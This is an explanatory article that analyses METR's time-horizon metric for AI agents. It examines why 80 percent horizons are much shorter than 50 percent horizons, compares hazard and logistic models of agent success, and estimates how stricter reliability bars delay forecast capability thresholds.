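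METR's original tasks are also much tidier than most research. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study. Code can also pass every test but be too badly organised to build on, and in later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on the automatic score.

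In January, METR's suite had no tasks in which an agent exchanges messages with a person, which makes very long horizons hard to interpret. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job without that feedback. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, so a test without other people leaves out much of what makes those projects difficult.

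Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models were poor at interpreting what they saw. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A research project that is mostly programming could therefore fail at a single step that requires using a website, even if a person would find that step easy.

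Companies have begun to publish data on how agents perform on their own employees' tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the work its staff give them than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check. The investor and author Ramez Naam compared such data with METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He found that extrapolations from the chart gave 80 percent horizons 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, which implies extrapolated horizons of roughly nine and six hours.

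The comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over directly to real work, but the exact ratios deserve less confidence. Naam didn't have METR measurements of the models in question, so he inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Real work also includes some tasks that nobody could complete as requested, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall:

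$$\frac{0.80}{0.85} \approx 0.94$$

A few impossible tasks at each length can reduce an 80 percent time horizon from hours to minutes. They would also reduce an expert's horizon, so a fair comparison would need the success rate of OpenAI's and Google's employees on the same tasks.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR's formula depends on an assumption about how difficulty grows. Every tenfold increase in human time has to make a task harder by the same amount, whether the increase is from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours. With GPT-5's slope of 0.83, each such step multiplies the odds of failure by

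$$10^{0.83} \approx 6.8$$

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relation with a flexible curve, f, that could bend wherever the data required but could never go down:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{success})}{1 - P(\text{success})} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here α describes the ability of a particular AI, while β and f are the same for all AIs. METR in effect assumes that f is a straight line. In a more detailed version, Nguyen and Fithian also gave each task its own difficulty, even if two tasks had the same human time. They allowed for similarities within a family of tasks and for an agent being more likely to fail a task it has already failed.

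They found that f is nearly straight over most of its range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's method in which all models share one slope, so the flat stretch is unlikely to be an accident of the fit.

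The leading models crossed this flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, as the horizon rose from about four minutes (GPT-4) to about an hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Some of the apparent progress in those years may have needed little improvement in ability. But the horizon has since grown to about 40 hours, more than five doublings in less than two years. All of that growth happened above the flat stretch, so the stretch can't explain the fast trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they find that human time is a good guide to difficulty across METR's tasks as a whole.

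Human time predicts agents' success less well in other kinds of work. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, agents struggled with 76 percent of the tasks that were hard for people and 44 percent of those that were easy for people. Longer tasks took the agents more steps, but their success depended partly on how well they could read the screen and respond to it, which human time doesn't measure.

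Nobody yet knows whether there is another flat stretch among tasks that take weeks. If tasks of 40 and 120 hours were about equally hard for AI, because the longer ones mostly involved more of the same work, a minor improvement could triple a model's horizon. The model would then cross a 100-hour threshold almost as soon as a 50-hour one. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the relation between human time and difficulty alongside the horizons as benchmarks expand to longer tasks. To reveal a flat stretch this way, METR would need accurate human times for many week-long tasks, and each attempt at one takes a professional a week.

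## Why is the 80 percent horizon so much shorter than the 50 percent horizon?

An agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so tasks must be much shorter for it to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 50. GPT-5's original 80 percent horizon, for example, was about 26 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Chance explains part of the gap, since an agent sometimes fails at a task it usually completes. Tasks of the same length also vary a lot in difficulty, so an agent that completes many long tasks still fails at some short ones. Researchers disagree about how much each factor contributes.

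### How the slope sets the gap

The size of the gap follows from METR's logistic curve, in which the horizon at success rate q depends on the 50 percent horizon h and the slope β:

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The fraction in brackets is the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. The odds are 1 at a success rate of 50 percent, 1/4 at 80 percent, 1/9 at 90 percent and 1/99 at 99 percent.

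With a slope of 1, the odds of failure fall in proportion to task length, so the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of h. With a shallower slope, the task has to be much shorter still to reduce the odds by the same amount. The table shows both cases for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, about the level of the leading models in November 2026.

| Success rate | Fraction of h, β = 1 | Horizon, β = 1 | Fraction of h, β = 0.6 | Horizon, β = 0.6 |
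|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 1/4 | 10 hours | about 1/10 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1/9 | 4 hours 27 minutes | about 1/39 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 99% | 1/99 | 24 minutes | about 1/2,100 | about 1 minute |

Real models have slopes in this range. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted logistic curves to METR's public data. Among the ten most capable models in the newer dataset, the slopes ran from about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Putting Zhao's estimates for these two models into the formula gives the following horizons:

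| Success rate | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 hours 38 minutes | 11 hours 4 minutes |
| 80% | 55 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 90% | 25 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.6 is far ahead at 50 percent, barely ahead at 80 percent and behind at 90 percent. The lower rows are very uncertain, because a few failures on trivial tasks can flatten the curve. But they show that two models' ranking can reverse on the same test results when the reliability threshold changes.

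A change in the fitting method can also move the two horizons in opposite directions. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mistake that inflated the 50 percent horizons of strong models until March 2026 also generally shortened the 80 percent horizons of all models.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation, that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Statisticians call this risk the hazard, the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task given no failure so far.

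Suppose the hazard is 1 percent per minute. The agent completes 99 percent of one-minute tasks, and its chance of completing a task of t minutes is 0.99 multiplied by itself t times. That chance drops to one half at about 69 minutes, so the 99 percent horizon is 1/69 of the 50 percent horizon. The 90 percent horizon is about 10 minutes, or 1/7 of the 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is about 22 minutes, or 1/3. These ratios are the same for any constant hazard, because

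$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h} \quad\text{and so}\quad t_q = h \log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

The 50 percent horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If it gets through the first hour of a long task, its chance of getting through the next is still one half. Task length is measured by how long a human would take, so the half-life doesn't depend on how fast the agent runs.

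One reason to expect a constant hazard is that a task consists of many steps, and a mistake at any of them could end the attempt. An agent that is very good at each step can still fail most long tasks because it has so many chances to make such a mistake. In this account, all tasks of a given length are equally hard, and the gap between the two horizons comes entirely from chance.

Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data well, but so do other explanations. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares an agent's attempt at a task to a contest between two players. A Bradley–Terry score predicts who will win such a contest, much as an Elo rating does in chess. If the agent's score is h and the task's score is its human time t, the agent wins with probability

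$$\frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

This is METR's curve with a slope of 1. The derivation doesn't use a risk per minute, and task length matters only as an indicator of the task's strength as an opponent. A constant hazard predicts an 80 percent horizon of about a third of h, and the contest predicts a quarter, which is too close for METR's data to separate them easily. The predictions differ more on long tasks. At four times the 50 percent horizon, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 6 percent, and the contest gives 20 percent.

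### Could the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard changes during a task by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve has one more parameter than Ord's model, the shape κ:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

The hazard is constant if κ is 1. It rises over time if κ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out. It falls if κ is below 1, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

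Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but κ showed no clear trend as models improved. Hamilton interpreted these results to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models make random errors throughout.

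The table shows what these shapes would mean for an agent and a person with the same 50 percent horizon, next to an agent with a constant hazard.

| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Agent (κ = 0.6) | Person (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of h/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on tasks of h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on tasks of 10h | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 1/3 of h | 1/7 of h | 1/21 of h |
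| 99% horizon | 1/69 of h | about 1/1,200 of h | about 1/93,000 of h |

A low κ raises the success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. The last row also shows why these curves shouldn't be trusted far from the middle. It implies, absurdly, that a person with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks shorter than a third of a second.

Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to those of other models, because its excellent 50 percent horizon and only average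 80 percent horizon had led him to expect a low, human-like κ. He suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

The data are also insufficient to tell whether a Weibull or a logistic curve is better. Each curve did better on seven of the 14 models in Hamilton's main comparison, and the logistic curve did slightly better in a joint analysis of all models. The two curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20 and 80 percent, but at 99 percent, Ord writes, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards the 99 percent horizon as deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart could take more than 10,000 easy tasks.

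### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Zhao argues that neither curve, whichever fits better, can show how an agent's risk changes during a task. METR compares success on one set of hour-long tasks with success on a different set of two-hour tasks, rather than tracking how an agent's risk changes from the first hour of a task to the second. If each set contains both easy and hard tasks, the hazard can seem to fall even though it is constant within every task.

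Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart would see the following:

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent hazard per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% | 22% |
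| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% | 8% |

The apparent hazard drops from 28 to 8 percent per hour as tasks get longer, even though the real hazard stays at about 7 percent per hour for easy tasks and 50 percent for hard ones. At eight hours, the agent already fails almost all the hard tasks, so making tasks even longer mostly adds failures on the easy ones, where its hazard is low.

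Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao shows that every logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. A curve with a slope of 0.8 could also come from tasks whose hazard falls slightly, or from tasks whose hazard rises in proportion to the agent's progress, if difficulty varies enough. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these possibilities, since they all produce exactly the same curve.

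Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the leading models. Hamilton's estimates might therefore reflect variation in task difficulty, with a constant hazard. The human estimate has an additional problem, because METR's data combine attempts by many people with different skills.

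### How much do tasks really differ?

METR's repeated runs show whether the same tasks keep defeating the same agent. They largely do. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the tasks near its 50 percent horizon. If it had instead had an even chance on every task, six attempts would have agreed only

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 3\%$$

of the time.

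The same pattern appears across METR's whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83 percent of the pairings of one AI with one task, the repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If difficulty depended only on how long a task takes humans and the runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. Even 60 percent is high, because many of the tasks are very easy or nearly impossible for a given AI.

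Human time is still a good guide to difficulty overall. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from which models could solve them and compared these estimates with METR's human times. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81 percent of the variation in difficulty. But METR's tasks take from a few seconds to many hours, and across such a wide range even a rough guide will explain most of the variation. Among tasks of about the same length, human time is almost no help in predicting which ones an agent will fail.

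Some failures do come from chance. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of reliability tests on AI agents, reports that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. Reliability barely improved on open-ended tasks, which include much of AI research. This is compatible with the high agreement in METR's data, because an agent can be inconsistent on the tasks it is able to solve and still fail many others every time.

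### What repeated runs can show about risk

Zhao used the agreement between runs to work out whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a task. The method compares the usual 50 percent horizon with a two-run horizon, which is the time humans take on tasks that an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing in both of two attempts.

If the hazard is constant, completing a two-hour task twice exposes the agent to the same total hazard as completing a comparable four-hour task once, so its chance of success is the same. The two-run horizon is therefore half the ordinary one. This is true even if some tasks are much harder than others, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

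If the hazard falls during a task, a task of twice the length has less than twice the total hazard. Only a task more than twice as long is as demanding as two successes, which makes the two-run horizon less than half the ordinary one. A rising hazard has the opposite effect. Zhao describes the hazard within each task with a shape k, which works like Hamilton's κ but applies to a single task rather than to a mixture:

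$$\text{two-run horizon} = \frac{h}{2^{1/k}}$$

For an agent with an ordinary horizon of four hours, a constant hazard (k = 1) gives a two-run horizon of two hours. A falling hazard with k = 0.6 gives about 1 hour 16 minutes, and a rising hazard with k = 2 gives about 2 hours 50 minutes.

Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard. For GPT-5 in the newer dataset, the estimated two-run horizon was about 73 percent of the ordinary one, which implies a rising hazard. In the main formal analyses, no model had a 95 percent confidence interval entirely on the side of a falling hazard. The table counts the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes, whose interval was entirely on the side of a rising hazard.

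| Runs and tasks included | Older dataset | Newer dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from batches started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row shows a serious weakness in the evidence for a rising hazard. That evidence disappears from the newer dataset when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times, which should be more accurate than METR's estimates. It also disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with estimated times. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or differences between the kinds of task might be responsible, but could not identify the cause.

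The method also depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that repeated runs of the same task are independent. Runs that start together may share a faulty server, for example, and fail together for reasons unrelated to the task. This would produce extra agreement between runs and make the hazard seem to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs from batches started at least an hour apart, but a fault that lasted for days would affect those too.

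Zhao also assumes that difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length, whereas Nguyen and Fithian's model lets the variation change with length. Zhao further assumes that the overall curve is logistic, and that METR's decisions about which tasks to run more often did not distort the mix of difficulty. In one simulated example with a constant hazard, selecting easier tasks for analysis produced an estimate that wrongly implied a falling hazard.

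The hardest assumption to accept is that a shorter task is like the beginning of a longer one. A two-hour task might be fixing a bug and a four-hour task designing a program, and the first two hours of designing a program aren't much like fixing a bug. Without this assumption, Zhao's result shows only that the difficulty of tasks grows more than proportionally with the time they take humans, not that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works.

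Zhao's criticism of the earlier studies is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rising hazard. Whether the hazard rises or falls affects when a supervisor should check an agent's work. If it falls, the supervisor should check the early work and can then leave the agent alone more safely, but if it rises, perhaps because small mistakes accumulate, the final hours need the most attention. An experiment could settle the question by giving agents the same task at several lengths and running each version many times, with deliberate errors inserted in some runs to see whether the agents recover.

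### 80 percent of tasks, or 80 percent on each task?

Two agents with the same 80 percent success rate can be reliable in different ways. Suppose a laboratory has ten tasks of the same length. Agent A has an 80 percent chance of completing any of them on each attempt, while Agent B always completes eight and never the other two. If the laboratory can recognise a failure and try again, a second attempt raises Agent A's success rate to 96 percent but doesn't help Agent B. Agent B's failures are easier to plan around, though, because they always occur on the same tasks.

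*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) showed how much variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length can affect a time horizon. Moss fitted a statistical model in which each task has its own difficulty, and defined the 80 percent horizon in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80 percent chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

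The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks reduce the average by more than easy tasks raise it. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance on a task of average difficulty. Half of the tasks of that length are average, a quarter are so easy that it succeeds 98 percent of the time, and a quarter are so hard that it succeeds only 20 percent of the time. Its success rate on a random task is

$$0.5 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 98\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 69.5\%$$

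Easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because no success rate can exceed 100 percent, so the laboratory has to assign shorter tasks to get back to 80 percent. At 50 percent, the success rate can rise as far as it can fall, so Moss's two definitions agree.

In Moss's analysis, the typical and marginal 80 percent horizons usually differed by a factor of about ten. The gap was larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 48 seconds. METR's original figure for the same model was about 15 minutes. Moss prefers the marginal horizon because someone who hands over a new task doesn't know whether it is easy or hard for its length.

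Moss at first concluded that METR was reporting something like the typical horizon and so overstated what agents can do at 80 percent. METR staff disagreed, arguing that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones. Moss accepted that METR doesn't calculate the typical horizon but doubted that its figure matches the marginal one either. The METR staff compared three estimates for one recent model at the same success rate: a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes, both from Moss's analysis, and METR's own figure of 42 minutes.

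Moss's marginal horizons may be too short because Moss treated METR's human times as exact, although many are rough estimates. If METR lists a four-hour task as taking one hour, the task will look very hard for its length, and Moss's model will treat the error as real variation in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model that handled estimated times separately. It gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models, though mostly within METR's margin of error.

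Errors in human completion times also flatten METR's curve, because they mix long tasks in with short ones. METR staff expect removing these errors would make the slope steeper and the 80 percent horizon longer. Some of the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons therefore probably comes from measurement error rather than from the agents themselves. Moss thinks any estimate of the 80 percent horizon from the public data will depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

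Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates change little between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30, which adds to the uncertainty in the 80 percent horizon. If an agent succeeds on 79 percent of 5-minute tasks and 77 percent of 25-minute tasks, an improvement of three percentage points could move its 80 percent horizon from under 5 minutes to 25. GPT-5's original 80 percent horizon was near the upper end of this range.

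### Succeeding several times in a row

Another measure of reliability is whether an agent can repeat a success. Pass^k is the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found that this kind of consistency diverges from success on a single attempt as tasks get longer, so testing an agent once per task can be misleading for long tasks.

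Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría used METR's data to calculate pass^4 time horizons. An agent's pass^4 horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon in the older dataset and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one. If these ratios held for an agent with an ordinary 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, its pass^4 horizon would be about 17 hours.

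This is a smaller drop than one might expect. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the attempts were independent, four successes in a row would have a 50 percent chance only if each attempt had a success rate of

$$0.5^{1/4} \approx 84\%$$

With GPT-5's original slope of 0.83, the 84 percent horizon is about a seventh of the 50 percent horizon. The pass^4 horizon is much longer than the 84 percent horizon because an agent succeeds on mostly the same tasks each time. Once it has completed a task three times, a fourth success is likely.

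Merlet Echavarría calls the difference a reliability gap. In Zhao's model, a ratio of 2.33 would also imply a rising hazard, with k at about 1.6. This doesn't independently confirm Zhao's result, since both analyses use METR's data and the interpretation depends on the same assumptions.

The pass^4 horizon is useful to a laboratory that wants an agent to run the same kind of experiment every night, because it measures whether the agent can repeat a success. If the laboratory instead gives the agent a new problem each week, it needs the 80 percent horizon to estimate how many of those problems the agent will solve. The same agent could have an 80 percent horizon of 4 to 10 hours even if its pass^4 horizon were 17 hours.

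Mahendrakar argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. The choice between them hardly affects the trend in the 50 percent horizon, but every forecast at high reliability depends on it. Mahendrakar recommends publishing how success rates vary from task to task over repeated attempts, which would let outsiders see whether an 80 percent score came from an agent like A or one like B.

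METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If the scorer wrongly rejected correct answers on one task in fifty, even a perfect agent would never reach 99 percent. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50 and 80 percent horizons, because the trends for those two are very similar.

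## How far does the reliability bar move the date on which a threshold is crossed?

Raising a threshold's reliability bar from 50 to 80 percent delays the date on which AI systems cross it by about 6 to 12 months at the current pace of progress. Raising it to 99 percent delays the date by roughly two to three years.

The bar also changes how capable a single model looks. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in METR's data that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

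### The delay formula

Suppose the leading agent's 50 percent horizon has just reached 40 hours, and its 80 percent horizon is an eighth as long, at 5 hours. The 80 percent horizon has to double three times to reach 40 hours. If horizons double every D months, this takes 3D months. In general, if the 50 percent horizon is R times as long as the horizon at the stricter bar, then

$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 R$$

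The formula doesn't include task length, so the delay is the same for a one-day threshold as for a one-month threshold, as long as D and R stay constant.

The table uses the 3.6-month doubling time from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. R depends on how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so the table includes a constant hazard and two logistic slopes.

| Reliability bar | Constant hazard | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
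|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months (R = 3.1) | 7 months (R = 4) | 12 months (R = 10) |
| 90% | 10 months (R = 6.6) | 11 months (R = 9) | 19 months (R = 39) |
| 99% | 22 months (R = 69) | 24 months (R = 99) | 40 months (R = 2,100) |

The leading models had a 50 percent horizon of about a working week in November 2026. If growth continues at the same pace, they will reach a one-week horizon at 80 percent reliability between May and November 2027, and at 99 percent between September 2028 and March 2030. The second range is wide because nobody has measured success rates that high on enough tasks to know which curve is right.

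The delay is proportional to the doubling time, so the choice of bar matters more when progress is slow. With the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated in 2025, raising the bar from 50 to 80 percent would delay the crossing by 11 to 23 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 estimates, predicted a return to that pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies would run out of room to scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. The November update showed no slowdown. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that progress could accelerate further, since METR found no bottleneck to prevent this. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the delay would shrink to 3 to 6 months.

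### What published horizons imply

METR's published horizons give values of R for individual models. The LessWrong forum user tdko collected several of the pairs below as METR released them. The 80 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is from a METR employee who was fairly sure it belonged to that model. The last two rows use Zhao's estimates from METR's later data.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | R | Delay at D = 3.6 months |
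|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.0 | 7 months |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 8 months |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 7.6 | 11 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first report | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Zhao | 11 hours 4 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes | 9.8 | 12 months |
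| Gemini 3 Pro, Zhao | 3 hours 38 minutes | 55 minutes | 4.0 | 7 months |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. According to the first report, its 50 percent horizon was 2.7 times as long, a gain that would take about five months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Its 80 percent horizon was only 1.5 times as long, which would take about two months at the same rate. The new model was therefore well ahead of schedule at the 50 percent bar and roughly on schedule at the 80 percent bar.

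For the models of late 2026, a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and slopes between 0.6 and 1 would give an 80 percent horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Naam extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated a much longer 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model on September 1. That estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's results because it would make R, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon, at most 1.5. This requires a slope of at least 3.4, more than three times the steepest slope Zhao found among the leading models. METR's new tasks may be harder for their length than the old ones, but the extrapolation probably overstates the models' 80 percent horizon.

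### Has the ratio been stable?

R rose from about 4 to at least 10 between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than a year apart. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed the change in February 2026. The 50 and 80 percent horizons had previously grown together, but Opus 4.6 was far ahead on the 50 percent chart and close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80 percent chart. Some suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50 percent estimates, and pointed out that a METR staff member thought so too.

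Noise is a plausible explanation. Gemini 3 Pro, released only a few months before Opus 4.6, had a ratio of about 4. Opus 4.6's ratio was also high partly because of an error, which METR corrected in March 2026.

The best evidence for a stable ratio is from Nguyen and Fithian. They compared METR's usual method, which gives each model its own slope, with a version in which all models share one slope and therefore the same R. The shared-slope version predicted results on held-out tasks better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, which suggests that most of the differences in slope between models are noise. The comparison did not test for a trend over time, so R could still be changing slowly.

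METR's method can also make R appear to grow even when agents have not become less reliable. METR fits the success curve with only two parameters, so it cannot adjust the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a new model does as well as its predecessor on short tasks but much better on very long ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter. This can lower the estimated 80 percent horizon even though the model has not become worse at any task. METR says that the 80 percent horizon began as something of an afterthought and that a more flexible curve would be better.

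R can also change for a more fundamental reason, which is that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. If an agent's 80 percent horizon is in this range and its 50 percent horizon is above it, R will be unusually large. This could have increased R for GPT-5, but not for Opus 4.6, whose 80 percent horizon was already about an hour. It may still affect the 99 percent horizon. With a slope of 1, that horizon would be about 24 minutes for the leading models of late 2026, so it could have grown quickly within this range and might grow more slowly above 30 minutes.

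If R is changing, the two horizons have different doubling times, and the delay depends on the doubling time at the stricter bar:

$$\text{delay} = D_{\text{strict}} \log_2 R_0$$

R₀ is the value of R, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon, on the day the 50 percent horizon crosses the threshold. Suppose R₀ is 10 and the 50 percent horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the 80 percent horizon grows at the same pace, it crosses the threshold 12 months later. If it doubles every 4.5 months, R doubles every 18 months and the delay is 15 months. If it doubles every 3 months, R halves every 18 months and the delay is 10 months. When R is growing, the delay is longer for thresholds with longer tasks, because R will be larger when the 50 percent horizon reaches them.

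### How growth and definitions affect the delay

Moss's updated analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives forecast dates at both bars, so its results show the delay directly. The table shows the forecasts for one-month tasks. Horizons double every 4.3 months under steady growth, and the doubling time gets shorter under the two accelerating curves.

| Growth | 50% | 80% on a task of average difficulty | 80% on a random task |
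|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 | February 2029 (5 months later) | October 2030 (25 months later) |
| Accelerating, quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 (3 months later) | January 2029 (14 months later) |
| Accelerating, power law | January 2028 | April 2028 (3 months later) | June 2029 (17 months later) |

The forecasts predate the November 2026 results, but the delays between the dates are still informative. Under steady growth, Moss's forecasts for a 125-year task have the same delays of 5 and 25 months, as the formula implies. Under accelerating growth, the delay for a random task is two months shorter at 125 years than at one month.

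The definition of 80 percent reliability matters at least as much as the growth curve. Moss writes that switching from average to random tasks changes the forecasts by at most about a year, but for one-month tasks under steady growth the difference is 20 months. Errors in the human times probably inflate Moss's ratio for random tasks, so the true delay is likely shorter than 25 months.

A threshold could also use human reliability as the bar instead of a fixed percentage. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a horizon as the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. The post suggests that AI could match human reliability on tasks of all lengths in about 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

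The human bar gets lower as tasks get longer, because people fail more often on long tasks too. On a logarithmic time scale, the point where the two success curves cross moves faster than the AI's own horizon by a factor of

$$\frac{\beta_{\text{AI}}}{\beta_{\text{AI}} - \beta_{\text{human}}}$$

If the human slope is 72 percent of the AI slope, this factor is about 3.6, enough to account for the difference between 6.8 and 1.9 months. When the two slopes are similar, a small change in the human slope has a large effect on the result. Many of the people METR timed gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, which makes human reliability look worse than it is.

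Any of these forecasts could fail for very long tasks. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a month-long project into smaller pieces, but rarely a one-hour task. If agents could divide projects in the same way, an agent that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. The delay between reliability bars would then almost disappear above that length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

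### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, a group of forecasters released AI 2027, a scenario of AI progress through 2027. One of its graphs showed the 80 percent horizon for coding tasks reaching four hours by the end of 2025. That August, METR measured GPT-5's 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, which tdko argued was strong evidence against the forecast. For the forecast to hold, a model with more than nine times that horizon would have had to appear within five months.

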